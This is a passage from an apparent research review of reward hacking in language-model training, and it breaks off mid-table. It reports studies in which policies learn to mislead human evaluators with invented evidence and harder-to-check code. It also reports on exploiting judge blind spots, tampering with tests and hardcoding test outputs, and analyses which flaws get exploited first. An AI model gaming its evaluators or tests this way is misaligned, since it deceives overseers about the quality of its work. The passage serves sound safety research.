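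Such experiments take little compute at small scale. Each of Wang's new pairings with the 0.5B policy took between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on an A100 GPU, for four runs of 200 steps. Policies that can write errors too subtle for a competent judge to catch would have to be much larger, so testing them would take much more compute.

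## Do capable policies find errors that weak labelers never flagged?

Most experiments on overoptimization have an answer key or a gold model that counts as right by definition. People who label a capable model's answers have neither. If they miss an error, the reward model trained on their labels can miss it too, and both will then rate answers containing that error highly. People do accept more wrong answers from policies after training, and so do judges that weren't used in the training. There is weaker evidence that trained policies find errors the starting policy never made, or that more capable policies do so more often.

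### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

For any set of answers, the gap between the reward and the truth has two parts:

proxy score − true quality = (proxy score − labeler's score) + (labeler's score − true quality)

A reward model can accept more of a policy's answers than are right for two reasons. It may depart from the labelers' judgment (reward-model error), or it may match their judgment when they are wrong (labeler error). Suppose a reward model accepts 90% of a policy's answers, the labelers would accept 80%, and 50% are right. Reward-model error accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap between acceptance and accuracy, and labeler error accounts for the other 30.

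Gold-model experiments such as those by Gao and colleagues measure only reward-model error, because they define the labeler's verdict as correct. A developer can catch reward-model error by showing the policy's latest answers to the labelers, who will reject some that the reward model scored highly, but this check can't reveal labeler error, because the labelers also accept the wrong answers that result from it.

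Some labeler errors do little harm. If a labeler picks the worse answer in a random 20% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula still gives the better answer a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, so with enough data the reward model ranks the answers correctly. But if the labeler always prefers the worse answer in one type of case that makes up a fifth of comparisons, such as when the worse answer cites an impressive statistic, the reward model learns that preference, and more labels from the same person reinforce it.

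### Training against approval

The main evidence about people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used a 7-billion-parameter policy for each of two tasks. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

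For the question-answering task, one reward model was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages, and another on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. The programming task had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the proxy accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the participants in a pilot study, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. The proxy's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people.

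Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. For each dataset, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the policy before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
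|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Human false-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to the policy failing different questions. When judging the policy trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss, which would give an error rate of 50%. They spent at least as much time on the trained policy's answers as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

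The starting policy also invented evidence for its wrong answers, but often the evidence was irrelevant or the argument contradicted itself. The trained policy invented more plausible evidence, chose better quotations and argued more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. They often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator recognized only the starting policy's program as wrong.

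Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward and had people evaluate 160 of the questions again. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

The question-answering half of this experiment has a serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens during training. In a check using GPT-4o, about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognize it because they received only the question, the two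 answers and the argument, not the passage.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new policy but removed the passage information again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve.

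Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected policy's wrong answers are. Accuracy can rise along with the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. In the original experiment, about half the answers were wrong both before and after training. People accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, or roughly 23% and 35% of all answers. If the corrected policy is wrong 28% of the time and people also accept 70.2% of its wrong answers, they would wrongly accept about 20% of all its answers. That is less than the starting policy's 23%, even though each error would be harder to catch.

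The critique also leaves two of the three settings largely untested. The task-specific reward model had the same missing passages, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain against a corrected version. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. They did not test how much of the effect this explains.

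Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. This has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three minutes. But the paper didn't mention the missing text, and a policy without access to the evidence can learn little except persuasion. The result still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which is that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect factual errors learned to write arguments that mislead people who can partly check the facts.

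### Other evidence from people

People accept wrong answers even from models that nobody has trained to persuade them, so some of the weakness that training exploits exists before any training. In a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that participants judged more answers correct when the model showed its reasoning or explained its answer afterwards. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is different from the false-positive rate, was highest when the explanation only supported the answer and lowest when it gave points for and against.

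Training a policy to fool a small model can also make it better at fooling people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models from the GPT-4 family solve grade-school mathematics problems for a smaller verifier, which predicted whether each solution was right. The policy was rewarded for right and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for wrong and convincing ones in its sneaky role. Each round began by training the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, so the sneaky policy had to find wrong solutions that the verifier still accepted.

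Over the rounds, the flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler. GPT-4 rated more of the individual steps as correct, and people working under a time limit became worse at judging these solutions, though better at judging the helpful ones. The policy never trained against people, so what it learned about the verifier must have carried over to them.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a policy finding errors that its evaluator had not met before. However, the experimenters used an answer key to reward the policy for being wrong. The result shows what a policy can find when it searches deliberately, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a right answer that convinces the judge gets the same reward as a wrong one that does.

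Kirchner and colleagues also found that rewarding only correct final answers made solutions harder for people to check. A policy can therefore become harder to evaluate without exploiting any evaluator's errors.

### A model that accepts its own mistakes

In Zhou's self-play experiments, one Qwen3 model is both policy and judge, so there is no capability gap at the start. With its reasoning suppressed, the model answers grade-school mathematics problems and scores its own answers without a reference answer. Direct preference optimization then trains it to prefer the answers it accepted to those it rejected. For the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model, this raised the rate at which the judge accepted answers from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

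Zhou then used the original, untrained judge to score wrong answers from before and after training, at three sizes and on 128 test problems:

| Model size | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Proxy–gold gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65% → 89% | 31% → 30% | 61 points |
| 8B | 44% → 93% | 32% → 33% | 62 points |
| 14B | 60% → 89% | 42% → 39% | 53 points |

The 14B model has the smallest gap because it gives fewer wrong answers, although its judge accepts about the same share of them as the other models' judges do. These runs don't test what happens when a policy becomes more capable than its judge, because the judge gets larger along with the policy.

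When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not change. A control experiment kept the same algorithm and problems but replaced the verdict with an exact check of the final answer. In the same comparison, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the proxy–gold gap changed by less than 1 point, so the inflation came from the judge's errors.

The new wrong answers also got past judges that had played no part in training. These figures are for the 4B policy on the full test set, in the run that Zhou describes as the most conservative of the three:

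| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

The rise was 20 points or more for the larger Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and only 9 for Llama. So some of what the policy learned works only on judges from its own model family, but much of it also works on others. A judge with 3.5 times the policy's parameters still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers.

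A labeler can fail to flag errors that it is capable of detecting, as these judges did. The Qwen3 4B judge can solve 93% of the problems when it works them out itself. When a prompt told it to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, apparently because seeing the proposed answer influenced its recomputation. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%.

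Having a judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. In a programming experiment, Zhou selected the program that each judge rated highest out of 16. Committing to a solution first reduced the 8B judge's proxy–gold gap from 38 to 23 points, but increased the 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The worry about weak labelers concerns judges like the 1.7B one, which can't reliably do the task themselves.

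The same training doesn't always lead to hacking. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### What a strong model learns from weak labels

A more direct way to study labeler error is to make the labeler weak on purpose. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) set the pattern by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak one, although it can also imitate the weak model's mistakes.

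Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied this to reward models. One of their teachers was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which trained on original preference labels and then relabeled other comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter student. They tested the student on new comparisons from the same dataset and from datasets it had never seen. The table gives accuracy after training on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness:

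| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (1B) | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Strong student, teacher's labels (8B) | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Same strong model, original labels (8B) | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

Anthropic Helpful was one of the worst cases. The student and its teacher both did little better than guessing, and even training on the original labels gave only 61% accuracy. Across all the unfamiliar datasets, and with a second pair of models from the Qwen3 family, students scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on the test dataset's own labels. Students trained on the original labels instead of the teacher's still fell 5.22 points short, so the teacher's errors accounted for the other 1.15 points, or about 18% of the gap.

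Weak labels were therefore a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. But the 5.22 points include disagreement between labelers as well as reward-model error. The datasets come from different labelers with different standards, so a student that has faithfully learned one group's preferences will lose accuracy on another's. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate this disagreement from reward-model error. When they penalized the student for moving its internal representations away from the pretrained model's, the part due to weak labels shrank to 0.23 points, but the rest of the shortfall remained.

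A reward model can be only slightly worse on average and still have a serious flaw, if its teacher is wrong about a rare kind of answer that optimization then makes common. Le and colleagues did not train policies against their reward models, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

### Mistakes where the teacher has no knowledge

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong student's mistakes fall within or outside what its weak teacher knows. The weak model taught the stronger one to prefer harmless answers while the student was also trained on a conflicting objective. In some runs this second objective directly rewarded the student for preferring harmful answers, and in others it came from helpfulness data. The models ranged from the GPT-2 series to Mistral 7B, with some larger Llama models in supplementary tests.

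The researchers counted a case as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then found the cases that the student got right without the second objective and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that are on cases known to the student but not to the teacher. If the second objective turns 100 right answers into wrong ones, and 40 of them are on such cases, the score is 0.4.

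In the reward-model experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher and sometimes exceeded 0.5. They rose when the student was stronger and fell when the teacher was stronger. Some of this is automatic, because a stronger student knows more cases that the teacher doesn't. But with GPT-2 XL as the teacher, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than this set of cases did. They concluded that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive.

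A simpler explanation is that the student learns the harmlessness preference only weakly where the teacher lacks knowledge, because the teacher's labels there are low-confidence or wrong. A second objective will overturn the weakest preferences first, even if the student has no representation of what its teacher knows. The experimenters also tried keeping only the labels on which the teacher was correct and confident, and the scores did not improve. This result also fits the simpler explanation, because the filtering leaves the student with no labels where the teacher lacks knowledge.

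The mistakes showed a similar pattern without a second objective, but Yang and colleagues say they can't separate deception from the effect of the teacher's wrong labels in that case. Under either explanation, a strong model's mistakes are concentrated where its supervisor is least able to notice them, and more so as the capability gap widens.

### New errors, or more of the old ones?

A judge's false-positive rate can rise even when the policy has found no new kinds of error. For example, a policy might make obvious errors, of which its judge accepts 10%, and subtle ones, of which the judge accepts 95%. If 35% of its wrong answers are subtle at the start of training, the false-positive rate is about 40%. If training raises that share to 90%, the rate rises to about 87%, although the policy was already making both kinds of error.

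Much of the evidence fits this second pattern. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong answers before training, and the policy already invented evidence. The trained policy did the same things more skillfully.

Zhou's results are mixed. After self-play, judges from three model families unanimously accepted wrong answers to 255 problems on which they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. On 117 of these problems, none of the three judges had accepted the earlier answer. But this compares only one answer per problem from each version of the policy, so the starting policy might have written the convincing wrong answer on another attempt.

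The programming experiment suggests that an untrained policy could often already make the errors that a judge misses. When the judge picked its favorite of 16 programs from an untrained policy, the proxy–gold gap rose from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Best-of-n only selects among answers the policy already produces, so a large gap doesn't require new errors. Reinforcement learning could go further, but the policy must write an error at least once before training can reinforce it.

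| Experiment | What happened to the errors | How capability varied |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Existing kinds became more convincing | One policy size per task |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Kept getting past a retrained verifier, under a reward for being wrong | Policy larger than its verifier |
| Zhou | Convincing errors became more frequent, and some may be new | Policy and judge grew together |
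| Le and colleagues | Student inherited some of its teacher's errors | Student always stronger than its teacher |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistakes collected where the teacher lacked knowledge | Student and teacher varied separately |

Only Yang and colleagues varied the stronger model's capability while keeping the same supervisor. Their stronger models learned from a fixed set of answers and didn't search for new ones, so the result can't establish that a more capable policy finds more of the errors its labelers miss.

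To test whether capable policies find errors that weak labelers never flagged, experimenters would need to train policies of several sizes against the same reward model. The people whose labels trained that reward model would then judge the policies' wrong answers to problems that every policy failed. To identify new errors, the experimenters could sample several hundred answers per problem from each policy as it was before training and look for the same mistakes. If an error fools the labelers after training but never appears in those samples, that would be strong evidence that the policy discovered it during training.

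## How does a policy come upon a blind spot?

A policy usually finds a blind spot by chance. Training can reinforce an error only if the policy happens to write it and the judge accepts it, so which blind spot the policy exploits depends on both models.

### Counting the rewards a flaw will earn

Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in an exposure score, which a developer can calculate before training:

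exposure = (responses per training step) × (share of responses with the flaw) × (judge's false-positive rate for the flaw)

A flaw's exposure is the average number of times per step that it is rewarded at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 2% of them contain one flaw, and the judge accepts that flaw 60% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. If 1% contain a second flaw, and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time, its exposure is about 2.3. The judge is more likely to accept the second flaw when it appears, but the first is rewarded more times per step, so the policy should exploit the first flaw before the second.

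### Planting flaws in a policy

To test this, Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as stray symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. The judges had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that language models accept some empty answers even when they have the reference answer.

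The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave answers of these 14 kinds in only 19 of roughly 175,000 sampled responses. At that rate, the combined exposure of the 14 kinds would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every such answer.

The experimenters therefore planted the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with worthless ones. They made three versions of the policy and varied the doses, so that each kind of flaw made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. A given judge's false-positive rate for a flaw was the same for all three versions, so only the rate at which the policy wrote the flaw changed. They measured that rate and recorded the exposure scores before training began.

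The 36 main runs used seven judges, and each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO. A flaw counted as exploited once accepted wrong answers of its kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest production rate in 2. In 5 of the 12, it was neither the most common flaw nor the one the judge accepted most often.

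The false-positive rate still helps predict whether a policy will exploit a flaw at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited flaw had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and higher exposure 97.4% of the time. The false-positive rate is less useful for predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first when the judge often accepts several.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. The starting step was close to inversely proportional to exposure, and exploitation did not begin for any flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs. For the invented flaws above, the fitted formula gives a start near step 89 for the first and near step 119 for the second if it had no competitor.

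In the main runs, worthless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. Six further runs had only two planted flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one of these runs, the policy wrote the first flaw in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy wrote the second in 0.6% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The policy exploited the first flaw before the second, and in all six runs it started with the flaw that had the higher exposure. Exploitation started at about two-thirds of the predicted step, so the timing formula is less reliable than the ranking.

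### Blocking one flaw

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the flaws. In two of these, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had first exploited in the original run. The policy exploited a different flaw instead. Exploitation began 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other, so closing a single blind spot delayed it only slightly.

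In six runs, a second flaw spread after the first, and only one of those runs had a block. Each time, the judge accepted the later flaw more often than the first. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average. Once most answers in a group have the first flaw, that average is close to the flaw's acceptance rate, so only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can beat it. So although exposure predicts the start of hacking, the false-positive rate may matter more later in a long run.

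The exposure account also helps explain an odd result in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), where a policy hacked a judge that had been fine-tuned to grade mathematics more accurately, but did not hack the original judge. When Lyu and colleagues tested both judges, the fine-tuned one accepted two of the worthless answers on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but worse at grading answers that ordinary tests don't include.

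### Why hard problems matter

In the main runs, the policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard set in seven pairs and never on the easy set. Some flaws on easy problems went unexploited despite exposures as high as 9.4.

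The reason lies in how GRPO turns rewards into updates. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem and the judge accepts a share q of them, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7). GRPO subtracts the average from an answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. For an accepted answer it is:

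(1 − q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and the advantage is 0.5. A wrong answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem therefore gets about five times the reinforcement of one it accepts on an easy problem.

A flaw also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it, so it gains on balance only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. Lyu and colleagues capture this in a second score, where p is the share of responses with the flaw and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it:

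expected advantage = p × (f − q) / √(q(1−q))

The two invented flaws show the effect of difficulty:

| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 2% | 1% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Expected advantage, judge accepts 20% of all answers | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Expected advantage, judge accepts 65% of all answers | −0.002 | 0.005 |

On easy problems, training suppresses the first flaw because the policy's ordinary answers do better. The acceptance rates in the table are close to the real ones, which were about 20% on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The second score also predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

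If the judge accepts everything, the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed this in an experiment where a program could compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain access-control decisions by citing the relevant facts. One scorer checked only whether the policy stated the right decision, so the score did not depend on the quality of the explanation. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so 137 of 150 training steps gave it no signal. The true reward changed little, from 0.731 to 0.714.

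A better scorer caused a larger drop in the true reward. It checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations with extra facts, and the true reward fell to 0.667 while the score was 0.940. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit a scorer where it is lenient toward behavior they can reach, which is close to the idea behind exposure.

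### Difficulty without training

Harder tasks also lead to more hacking when there is no training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available, such as reading an answer from a stray file. Harder versions took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The smallest increases could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models.

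In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three puzzle games with planted shortcuts. They tested five models at five levels of difficulty, and most hacked more as the games became harder.

A likely reason for these increases is that a shortcut saves more effort when the legitimate solution is longer. GRPO's advantage formula can't explain them, because the models weren't learning during the tests. During training, both effects would make shortcuts more common.

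### Where exposure falls short

A policy that starts with a low chance of exploiting a flaw may never find it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles where the models could also tamper with the test program. Only two learned to do so. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then hacked heavily during reinforcement learning, but Llama 3.1 8B still didn't, and the smaller models hacked much less. In separate runs with three 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers raised the share of cheating examples to between 5% and 20%, and all three models learned to hack.

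When hacking becomes common depends on more than how often the policy hacks before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A policy that hacked more before training sometimes took longer before half its responses were hacks. The number of responses per problem, the learning rate and the order of the problems all changed the timing.

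Two of these findings fit the exposure account well. Sampling more responses per problem made hacking start earlier, as expected if the policy must first produce a hack by chance. A hack that appears once in 1,000 responses has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64. Putting easy problems first also tended to make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks. When they used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose the problem order, hacking took hold 96.6% later on average.

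### What a more capable policy changes

A more capable policy writes fewer crude wrong answers, so its exposure to crude flaws falls. It can also make subtle errors that a weaker policy couldn't, so its exposure to subtle flaws rises from zero. If it makes a particular subtle error in 3% of its answers and the judge accepts that error 95% of the time, the exposure is 7.3 at 256 responses per step, more than twice the exposure to either flaw in the earlier example.

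Fewer problems are also hard for a stronger policy. The expected advantage of that subtle error is about 11 times larger where the judge accepts 20% of the policy's answers than where it accepts 90%. This may partly explain why Wang's larger policy was slower to fool most of its judges. But developers have little reason to keep training a policy on problems it already solves, and if they switch to harder ones, the expected advantage of exploiting the judge rises again.

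In experiments with coding agents, greater capability can raise or lower the chance that a policy finds a blind spot. The proxy in these experiments is a set of automated tests, not a learned reward model.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked a single feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The difference between the two pass rates is a proxy–gold gap.

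Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished them. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had one. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although individual runs varied widely around this trend.

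Most of the gap came from programs whose parts didn't work together, and deliberate exploits were rare. A weaker agent can therefore have a large gap just because it is worse at building software. The result shows that visible tests overrate weaker agents more, but not that weaker agents are better at finding loopholes.

The clearest exploit did take some skill. An agent had to write a C compiler, and an early attempt was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt looked up each visible test program in a table of stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the candidate with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. Nobody had trained the agent on these tests, so selection alone led to the exploit, as with best-of-n.

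### Hacking that appears with size

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models with GRPO on programming problems and found more hacking in larger models. The tests were incomplete, and a program could pass them in three known ways without solving the problem. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions, 48% of the 7-billion-parameter model's and 65% of the 14-billion-parameter model's.

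Beigi and colleagues also tracked what the largest of these models could do at each stage by asking it about a fixed set of solutions. It could assess whether a solution was correct from about step 27, predict what the tests would accept from about step 47, and explain how a wrong solution might pass from about step 103. Sustained hacking began only around step 164. They argue that these abilities prepare the model to hack. When they suppressed the related internal signals, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, but the model also lost some of its honest solutions, so the intervention did not affect hacking alone.

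When the experimenters closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the policy switched to the remaining one, much as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. Training on the complete tests cut the hack rate from 40% to 3%, but sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps of returning to the incomplete tests. The policy had apparently kept the ability to write hacks while hacks went unrewarded.

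The jump between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters resembles the abrupt transitions in the simulated environments described earlier, but it does not mark a general minimum size for hacking. Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy hacked readily once it had learned to write the flaws, and one of the two models that hacked without help in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment had 3 billion parameters. The exposure account suggests that the smallest model here rarely wrote a working exploit, but Beigi and colleagues did not report how often each model did so before training.

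Capability doesn't determine how often a model uses the exploits it can write. In Roth and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won a similar share of the games in which they didn't hack (58% and 57%), but Sonnet hacked in 9.5% of trials and GLM in 25.9%. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly with reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, and the other in 0.6%. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference.

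### From test suites to learned reward models

A policy can often find a blind spot more easily in a learned reward model than in a test suite. Both accept some bad work, and in both cases optimization can favor only what the policy produces. An exploit that gets around a test usually earns nothing extra until it fully works. A reward model gives graded scores, so a slightly longer or more confident answer may score slightly higher. Every policy's answers already vary in length and confidence, so training can increase both gradually without a lucky discovery.

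This may be why policy size made a large difference in Beigi and colleagues' experiments but little in Mahmoud and colleagues', where policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters all gained false credit from the same learned judge at a similar rate. A loophole in a test suite also tends to work every time, so how often the policy writes the exploit matters most. A learned judge may accept the same flaw on one problem and reject it on the next.

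Learned judges also have blind spots that take skill to exploit, as with the subtly wrong proofs mentioned earlier. These are more like loopholes in tests. The flaws Lyu and colleagues studied were simple enough for a small model to copy, and they trained only one size of policy, so their experiment doesn't show how exposure to harder-to-exploit errors grows with capability.

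## Does a KL penalty close the gap?

A KL penalty can keep a policy from drifting far enough to ruin its answers, but it doesn't make the proxy more accurate, and it can also prevent real improvement. It is still the usual defense against overoptimization, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular form of regularization in such training as of 2026. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers now omit the penalty when a rule checks the answers, but warns that omitting it is riskier with learned reward models and judges.

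### What the penalty limits

With a penalty of weight λ, training maximizes the following, where r is the proxy score, π the policy and π₀ the starting policy:

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In practice, training subtracts λ × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) from each answer's reward. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start and λ is 0.1, it loses 0.46 points.

The best possible policy has the form used earlier to explain why policy size might not matter:

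π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when π equals π*.

The gold reward doesn't appear anywhere in the solution. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, while the proxy alone determines the direction. Suppose a policy can give three kinds of answer to a prompt:

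| Answer | Proxy score | Gold score | Share at start | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 98% | 70.9% | 10.8% |
| Excellent | 3 | 3 | 1% | 14.5% | 44.6% |
| Exploits a blind spot | 3 | −3 | 1% | 14.5% | 44.6% |

Both unusual answers are rare under a strong penalty and become common as it weakens, but no value of λ makes the excellent answer more common than the exploit. The average proxy score rises to 0.87 at λ = 1 and to 2.68 at λ = 0.5, while the average gold score stays at zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for correcting the reward instead.

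### Does it do more than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have.

At any given KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. Because the penalty widened the proxy–gold gap, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they couldn't explain why.

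If a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, choosing its weight λ without a gold reward is as hard as choosing when to stop. Liu and colleagues saw similar reward hacking at every penalty weight they tried.

A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues varied it in their creative-writing experiment, using an answer-only judge and five weights from 0.1 down to 0.002. In their online version of direct preference optimization, the weight is called β and plays the role of λ. The weakest setting gave the best stories according to the gold judge:

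| Penalty weight | Peak gold rating (Elo) | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
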